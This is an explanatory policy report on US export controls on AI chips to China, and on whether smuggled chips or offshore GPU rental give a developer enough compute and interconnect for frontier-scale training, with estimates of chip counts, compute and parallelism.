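# Whether smuggled chips and offshore GPU rental suffice for frontier-scale AI training

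## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what are the two ways round them?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Chinese companies have continued to use them. Some have bought smuggled chips, which intermediaries, many of them in Southeast Asia, passed on without the licence that US law requires. Others have rented chips in foreign data centres and used them over a network, which US law broadly allowed until November 2026. It is well established that both happen, but much less clear whether either gives a Chinese developer enough computing power, in a usable form, to train a model as strong as the best American ones.

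### Chips, servers and clusters

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images, which requires doing the same small calculation on many points at once. AI models need much the same kind of computation. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia added circuits specifically for these multiplications from 2017 on. Fast memory beside the processing cores holds the weights. A chip therefore has two important speeds, the number of operations its cores can perform each second and the number of bytes that can travel from memory to the cores each second, which engineers call memory bandwidth.

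A server is a machine holding several chips joined by short, very fast links. Servers in Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 of 2022 and its relatives) usually hold eight chips. A rack is a cabinet of such equipment, and in the newer Blackwell generation Nvidia also sells whole racks in which 72 chips share such links. A cluster is a set of servers or racks on one fast network, so that all the chips can work on a single job. A thousand servers scattered over a hundred buildings are not a cluster in the ordinary sense, even though they contain as many chips as a thousand servers in one hall. The links at every level, inside the server and across the building, are called the interconnect.

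The difference matters because of how training works. A model in training processes a batch of data, compares its predictions with the actual data, adjusts its weights slightly and repeats this many thousands of times. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the most tightly coupled, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. When thousands of chips share this work, they must keep combining their adjustments, so one slow link can hold up all of them. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, tolerates slow links far better. Different users' questions are independent, so a company can answer them on separate servers in separate countries.

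### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips differ so much in performance that analysts often convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. An H100 can perform just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, can perform about 296 trillion, or 0.15 H100e, so 100,000 H20s equal only 15,000 H100e.

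The conversion is handy, but it leaves a lot out, as Nvidia's published specifications show.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links to other chips in the server or rack (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 1 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2.3–2.5 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

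The H20 looks feeble in the first column and beats the H100 in the second. A rough calculation shows why that matters for inference. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes an H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 about 21. The arithmetic for that token is roughly two operations per parameter, and even the H20 finishes it in half a millisecond. With a single user, then, the "weak" chip is the faster one. The picture changes as users are added, since one pass through the memory can serve many of them at once. On these figures the H20's cores become the limit at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at nearly 300, and past that point the H100 pulls well ahead. (This ignores the memory that each conversation itself takes up, and no chip reaches its peak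 speeds in practice.)

Training is at the far end of that scale, because each weight fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens at a time. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), processing speed usually limits training, and memory bandwidth usually limits inference. An H100e total is therefore a fair first guide to training capacity but a poor one to inference capacity. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

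An H100e total also doesn't show whether the chips share a network. The H800 counts as a full H100e in the table, even though Nvidia cut its link speed to less than half the H100's to comply with the export controls.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. That rule required a licence for chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. For about a year, it could sell them to China without a licence.

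The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October, dropped the link-speed test and relied on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia had slowed the links in the H800, but its next design, the H20, kept fast links and ample memory and gave up most of its processing speed instead. This kept the H20 below the new limits, which regulators had designed around training, and it was still a good chip for inference.

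In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, which stopped sales. By July it had reversed course and promised to grant the licences. Few chips seem to have shipped as a result. IFP said that the approvals covered only limited quantities as of December 2025. By then Chinese regulators had also banned H20 imports to push buyers towards domestic chips.

The larger change came with the H200, a Hopper chip with the H100's processor and better memory. In November 2025 the administration had refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. On 8 December, President Trump announced that H200s could go to approved customers (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January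 2026. Officials would now consider applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. According to Tang and Tran's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the heavy conditions included capping shipments to China at half the volume going to US users and routing the chips through an American testing laboratory so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Even so, they cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s.

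The new policy would have been a big shift. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hopper chips, and Chinese laboratories with free access to H200s could have matched American training clusters at about 50 per cent greater cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the policy could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

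China has actually received much less. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the situation in mid-November. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. But Beijing was withholding permission for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips remained in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that shipments had stopped. She did not give a reason or say whether they would resume.

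At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. That is consistent with ten approved customers receiving roughly 10,000 each, but far below a stockpile of 600,000. Either most of the stockpile had not yet been booked as sales that quarter, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from unnamed sources, is too high. The deliveries of about 10,000 per firm seem a safer guide to how many H200s are running in mainland China.

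Washington still allows no licensed sales of Blackwell chips to China, so finding them in a mainland data centre in 2026 suggests smuggling. The presence of H200s alone does not, because a Chinese company may have bought them under an American licence.

### Owning chips and renting them

Export controls apply to the movement of goods and to who receives them. Smuggling here means getting a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it has no licence. This is usually done by diversion, in which an apparently legal sale is followed by an illegal onward transfer. Often a front company buys the chips for a concealed customer.

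A Chinese firm that wants to own the hardware still faces the controls if it buys through a subsidiary abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself is located. An exporter would therefore need a licence to sell a rack of Blackwells to a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary for a site in Johor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement was still in force, after exporters had asked whether it had lapsed.

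It could, however, rent one. In offshore rental, or remote access, a data-centre operator outside China owns and keeps the chips, while the customer sends in data and programs and takes out results. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

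The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025) warned that access to such chips for training AI models could require a licence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, this requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it did not cover an ordinary commercial rental. A rental could also be a cover for something else. If the foreign operator was really a front for a Chinese owner, for instance, the offence would lie in how the operator got the chips.

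The record therefore supports little more than calling offshore rental "generally lawful", and that description is now in some dispute. A BIS rule filed on 16 November 2026 requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments.

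Tang and Tran point out that owned hardware can be cheaper and more predictable for a developer than rented capacity, and is less exposed to a change of policy. They also expect pressure on either smuggling or rental to push demand into the other, so tighter rules on cloud access could increase smuggling.

### Four tests of sufficiency

If access to chips limits who can train frontier models (the strongest models of a given date), it also limits who can publish their weights. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Effective controls would therefore affect which models people worldwide can download, and evasion on a large enough scale would undo that effect.

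A frontier-scale training run, meaning one about as large as those behind the strongest models of its day, has several requirements that must be met at once, and smuggling or offshore rental could meet some but not others. No single figure can therefore settle whether these routes suffice, though public argument tends to rely on one, such as the number of smuggled chips or the value of a rental contract.

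The most obvious requirement is that a route supply enough total compute to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time. Estimating that compute means converting the route's chips to H100e and multiplying by the share of peak speed that real training achieves. National totals can mislead because rival companies hold the chips separately and use many of them for inference.

The chips must also be connected to one another. Fifty thousand chips spread in small lots among dozens of buyers might easily provide enough total compute and still be unable to train one large model, unless developers have found ways to train across slow links. Rental has the advantage here, at least in theory, because a foreign operator can openly build a large data center with the right network.

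Large training runs can last for months, so they also need dependable access to chips. Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's normal support, and replacements for failed parts may have to be smuggled too. Rented chips come with support, but the renter can lose access if a regulator or a nervous provider ends the contract.

The last test is whether there is evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model on chips obtained in either way. An indictment is an allegation, and a count of smuggled chips is usually an estimate. A guilty plea or a developer's own account of its hardware can be much stronger evidence. Even if a company is proven to have held the chips, it may have used them to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model.

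## How much computing power does a frontier training run need?

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers that the chips perform. Two formulas tie that total to the model and to the hardware. The first estimates how much work a model requires:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, in training as in inference. Training then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter: two to pass the error back from layer to layer, and two to calculate the correction to the parameter. The formula omits some smaller computations, mainly the comparisons between each token and the ones before it.

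Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, the ones each token uses. The remaining parameters still take up memory but add almost no computation.

The second formula gives the work that a set of chips can do:

available FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

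Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in a real training run. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data and because failures interrupt the work. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Most published utilisation figures use the 16-bit speed as the peak.

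### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published enough detail to fill in both formulas. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pretraining, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the pretraining FLOP by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, a believable figure for a competent team. The H100 has the same 16-bit peak. The company said it used 2,048 chips, in which case pretraining would have taken 54 days.

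The agreement among these numbers shows that 2,048 chips would have been enough, but it can't prove that DeepSeek used only that many, because all the numbers come from the company itself.

DeepSeek also did most of its multiplications in 8-bit format, and its utilisation was only 17 per cent when measured against the 8-bit peak. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could in principle halve the number of chips a run needs, but the actual saving is smaller because some steps must stay at higher precision and the memory and links between chips do not speed up as much.

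### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the usual reference point for that year's frontier. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. xAI has not published a total, but it said it used Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips. If those had all been H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, they would have taken 73 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate is consistent with the hardware.

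A large part of that total went to reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. xAI said that it had run this stage at the scale of pretraining, and *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likewise puts reinforcement learning for Grok 4 almost level with pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, everything after pretraining took less than 5 per cent of the reported chip-hours.

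Most of Anthropic's strongest Claude models of 2026 seem to have taken less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some had used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

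机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the disclosed figure as compute per single training run. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training. Neither source explains how Anthropic counts compute for a model that started from an earlier model's weights. If the figure covers only the newest stretch of training, the model's total compute is higher.

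"Most" also leaves room for exceptions, which may well be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that "most" probably covers several models in the mid-sized Opus line, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more compute. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger successor whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. Nesov is an outsider, and he had just revised his earlier figure for the Opus models sharply downwards because of the disclosure, but nobody outside the company seems to have much better estimates. The other American laboratories keep their totals secret. Those totals could be higher if, as McCandlish believes, Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

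### How many chips a 90-day run takes

Outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, according to the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. At 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second and performs about 7 × 10²¹ operations under the same assumptions. Dividing each compute target by these figures gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days.

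| Target | Training FLOP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 scale | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 470 |
| 2025 frontier (Grok 4, estimated) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 71,000 |
| Late-2026 frontier, low (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 14,000 |
| Late-2026 frontier, high (Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 98,000 | 43,000 |
| Next generation (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 490,000 | 210,000 |

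The gap between the first row and the others matters most for smuggling and rental. A developer can train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on about 1,100 H100s, which fit in fewer than 140 eight-chip servers. A late-2026 frontier model needs between 30 and 90 times as many chips. A fairly small shipment can therefore be enough to train a large language model but far too small to train a frontier one.

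The H20 is of little use at this scale because each chip counts as only 0.15 H100s, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than a million of them. An H200 counts the same as an H100 here. In 90 days, a Chinese internet firm's 10,000 or so licensed H200s could therefore do the work of nine DeepSeek-V3 runs, or about a third of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. A developer willing to train for 180 days needs half as many chips, although its rivals may have released something better by then. If utilisation falls to 20 per cent, as it plausibly could on badly connected or unreliable hardware, the number of chips doubles. Good use of 8-bit arithmetic reduces it. The estimates could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, and for the late-2026 rows the FLOP figure is also uncertain. For the strongest models of late 2026, a reasonable working figure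 seems to be 100,000 H100s or a little over 40,000 B200s, with about a third of that as the low case.

The formula also treats every chip as if it could contribute fully to the same job, which depends on the network between them.

### The largest sites

American developers have been building sites that far exceed these requirements. Oracle and the data-centre company Crusoe are building a one-gigawatt campus for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, and *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives 2026 as the expected completion date. At full size the campus should hold more than 300,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip with about the same 16-bit speed as the B200, so the whole campus could in theory finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks. xAI has planned on a similar scale. In July 2025 Musk said the first batch of chips for its second large site, Colossus 2, would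 be 550,000 Blackwells.

How many H100s a B300 is worth depends on the measure. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares chips by total processing performance, the measure in the export rules, which counts very fast arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. The study puts the B30A at half of a B300 and almost twice an H100, which makes a B300 worth nearly four H100s. By 8-bit speed, a B300 is worth only 2.3 to 2.5 H100s. Abilene's 300,000 B300-equivalents are therefore worth more than a million H100s by the first measure and around 700,000 by the second. The lower number is the better guide to training because large training runs mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

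IFP projected that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 1 per cent of those for three months, so a leak of a few per cent of the global supply could in principle cover a frontier run. The difficulty for a developer relying on leaks is getting that many chips at the same time.

### The final run and everything else

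Even if one run needs 100,000 H100s or fewer, companies want several times as many, partly for inference. Answering customers' questions takes a great many chips. Much of the rest goes to research. Before a developer commits to a large run, it tests changes to the model's design, the training method and the mixture of data in hundreds of smaller ones. Some large runs also fail or produce a model that isn't worth releasing. Reinforcement learning requires more chips still, because the model has to generate an enormous number of attempts at problems to learn from.

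Outsiders can only estimate how much of a company's computing power goes to final training runs. Epoch AI notes that in January 2024 Meta planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 Hopper chips by the end of that year, though it never confirmed reaching that number. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 16,000 H100s, less than 3 per cent of the planned stock. Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements, so the other 97 per cent was not all for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that the final runs of released models accounted for only a minority of it.

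The contrast is even greater at Anthropic. Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours on the assumptions in the table. At $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, the run costs $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. Even if serving customers took up most of the $10 billion, the final run of a typical 2026 Claude model must have been a small part of Anthropic's spending.

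DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million cost figure covers the official training of DeepSeek-V3 but not the earlier research and experiments, as the company's report states. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used in that training by $2 per chip-hour.

A developer that gets its chips by evasion and has only enough for the final run would have to choose its methods with almost no testing, or copy them from others' publications, and would probably end up with a weaker model for the same FLOP. But most experiments are small, so a few hundred chips in one building and a thousand in another are still useful for them. Chips that could never train a frontier model together may therefore free a company's one good cluster to do so. Counting only the chips in the final run would miss that contribution.

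Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining was about equally good. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A developer that can't do a larger pretraining run can therefore still use its chips to improve a model through reinforcement learning.

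### Do better algorithms lower the bar?

The number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time as researchers find better designs, training methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by combining each year's publicly known model recipe with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025, and testing the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or by a little less than half each year.

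Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than DeepSeek-V3, so the rate of efficiency gains may be quite different at the frontier. The Claude models suggest it is faster there. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4 the year before. The comparison is between two companies, and the Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate, but the gap is hard to explain without large gains in efficiency. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms but stresses that compute is still an important foundation.

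OpenAI's figures initially seem consistent with this. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should track it as a shared measure of progress. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token.

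According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. At these losses, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent on a typical step (a geometric average), GPT-4 about 40 per cent and the later model about 47 per cent.

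Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one year at the later rate.

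This doesn't show that training has become seven times more efficient, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than training FLOP. Raschka wished for a version with FLOP on the horizontal axis, without which nobody outside the company can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger runs. In gw's fairly mundane explanation of the break, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved those problems in early 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used the spare computing power it had built up. If that is right, the chart reflects some reduction in the computing power needed for a given ability and some growth in the runs themselves.

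The measure has limits. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers possible but unlikely. The same post notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Loss covers only pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and most of the progress in those years came from work done after pretraining.

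If the efficiency gains are as large as they look, whether they help a developer with few chips depends on what it wants to do. Matching an existing model certainly takes less compute. backslashN finds this alarming, because many proposals for international agreements on AI assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If the necessary size keeps shrinking, clusters too small for anyone to watch will eventually be enough. Nesov replies that this may be further off than it sounds. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a second developer using those methods still needs 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. That requires 33,000 H100s instead of 98,000, which is still a large cluster.

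The second developer also has to know the methods. Patel and Han measured gains from methods that anyone could copy from public sources. The leading American companies keep their newest techniques secret, and a developer can't get them by buying or renting chips.

Keeping up with the frontier is harder than matching an old model, because a company with more chips can use the better algorithms too, and many of them help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical mixture-of-experts design that saves about 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer confined to small runs would gain less from such a technique, and might discard it after a small test showed little benefit.

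The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's low figures for 2026 may therefore not continue into 2027, and Nesov's guess for the company's next large model is five times his guess for Fable 5.0. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. If they do, both a smuggled or rented cluster of 30,000 H100s and the Abilene data center could produce much better models than they can today.

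## Must the chips sit in one connected cluster?

A developer with 33,000 H100s, the low case for a late-2026 frontier model, can finish training in 90 days only if all the chips work on the same model. Each chip processes a different slice of the data or holds a different piece of the model, so the chips must keep exchanging results. Engineers have four main ways to divide the work, which differ greatly in how much data the chips exchange and how often. Large runs usually combine several.

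### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to reduce the error. Once per training step, the groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's pretraining at about 235,000 steps, which works out at one every 20 seconds over 54 days.

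Data parallelism alone can't handle a large model, because a copy doesn't fit on a single chip. According to *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026), a common setup uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, the gradients and the running records that the training method keeps. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs about 8.6 terabytes, which takes 44 B200s to hold and leaves almost no space for the data they are processing.

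Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In the usual scheme, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and twice in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust its weights. In an 80-layer model whose intermediate result for each token is a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, the chips must combine lists of that size 320 times per token. Engineers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism within one server or rack.

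Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or server a block of consecutive layers, like the stations on an assembly line. In the same 80-layer model, a chip passes 16 kilobytes per token to the next block and later gets 16 kilobytes back, which an ordinary data-centre network can handle. The drawback is that chips sit idle while the later blocks wait for the first tokens of each batch and the earlier blocks wait for the errors to come back.

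Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different chips. In every layer that has experts, each token's intermediate result travels to the chips with the right experts and back again. Almost every chip therefore sends data to almost every other, in amounts that change from moment to moment. Expert parallelism let Wojdyla and his colleagues train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with about 23 billion active per token either way. But the run reached only 21.5 per cent utilisation, even on 72-chip racks, and the system discarded 3.4 per cent of token-to-expert assignments.

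### How fast the links are

A trillion-parameter model has about 2 terabytes of gradients in 16-bit format. The table shows how long it takes to send them over one link of each kind. Speeds are for one direction. Nvidia's advertised figures for links inside a server or rack are twice as high because they add both directions together.

| Link | Gigabytes per second, each way | Time to send 2 terabytes |
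|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chip to others in its server or rack | 900 | 2.2 seconds |
| H100 to others in its server | 450 | 4.4 seconds |
| H800 to others in its server | 200 | 10 seconds |
| One chip to the data-centre network | 50–100 | 20–40 seconds |
| One pair of optical fibres between sites, fully equipped | 6,400 | 0.3 seconds |
| One 100-gigabit line between sites | 12.5 | 160 seconds |
| Business internet connection, 10 gigabits | 1.25 | 27 minutes |
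| Home internet upload, 60 megabits | 0.0075 | 3 days |

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the fibre figure and the lower network speed, which is the speed of the 400-gigabit port serving each chip in a standard 72-chip rack. Meta has doubled the port speed in some of its racks.

In practice many links work at once. If 64 chips share one copy of the model, each handles about 31 gigabytes of gradients, which it can send in 0.6 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second. Averaging the gradients across copies takes about twice as long, because the chips have to add them up and then distribute the result. An exchange of a little over a second is tolerable if a step takes 20 seconds, and engineers can overlap much of it with computation.

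If half the copies of the model are in another city, connected by a single 100-gigabit line, the exchange between the two sites takes 160 seconds. Each step then takes 180 seconds instead of 20, and the chips are idle for almost 90 per cent of the time. A developer can fix this by installing more capacity, since one well-equipped pair of fibres could carry the same data in a third of a second, or by sending the data less often.

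Distance itself matters less. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 100 kilometres adds half a millisecond. That delay would make tensor parallelism impractically slow, because it needs hundreds of exchanges for each small group of tokens, but it is negligible for data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per step.

### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

In a 72-chip Blackwell rack, each chip can reach 71 others at 900 gigabytes a second. In an eight-chip server, it can reach only seven at that speed, and traffic to any other chip goes over a network 9 to 18 times slower. The server also has less memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, eight B200s can hold the full training state of a model with about 100 billion parameters, while a rack can hold nearly 900 billion. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model would need at least 11 servers, so much of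 the traffic to its experts would have to use the slower network.

Good engineering can make up for most of this. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, on H100s in eight-chip servers, reached nearly twice the utilisation of Wojdyla's run on racks, although Llama was easier to train efficiently because it was not a mixture of experts. IFP argues that buyers should compare whole clusters by price and performance, because companies can easily network servers together. It estimated that a training cluster of cut-down B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equivalent one of B300s. That estimate is based on peak processing speed and memory bandwidth, so it leaves out any loss from slower links.

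DeepSeek faced a harder version of the problem, because its H800s had slow links even inside the server. According to its technical report, the company avoided tensor parallelism, divided DeepSeek-V3 into 16 pipeline blocks, and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Without further changes, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek therefore fed data into the pipeline from both ends at once and arranged the work so that the chips could compute on one portion while sending another.

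DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's data crossed the network once per server and then spread over the server's internal links, which were still about three times as fast as the network. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

DeepSeek reached about 35 per cent utilisation, only a few points below Meta's on unrestricted H100s. So it seems to have put a lot of engineering effort into working around the slower links, and to have lost a modest amount of computing power to them. The run used only 2,048 chips, though, and it's unclear how well the same design would work on 30,000.

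Other teams have since trained very large models on hardware not designed for the purpose. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. Engineers had thought the links between chips on these machines were too great an obstacle.

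### Linking a few large sites

The largest American developers no longer fit all their chips into one building. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, as Shilov reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). Developers usually keep each copy of the model within one site and lay enough fibre between sites for the copies to average their gradients at every step (data parallelism).

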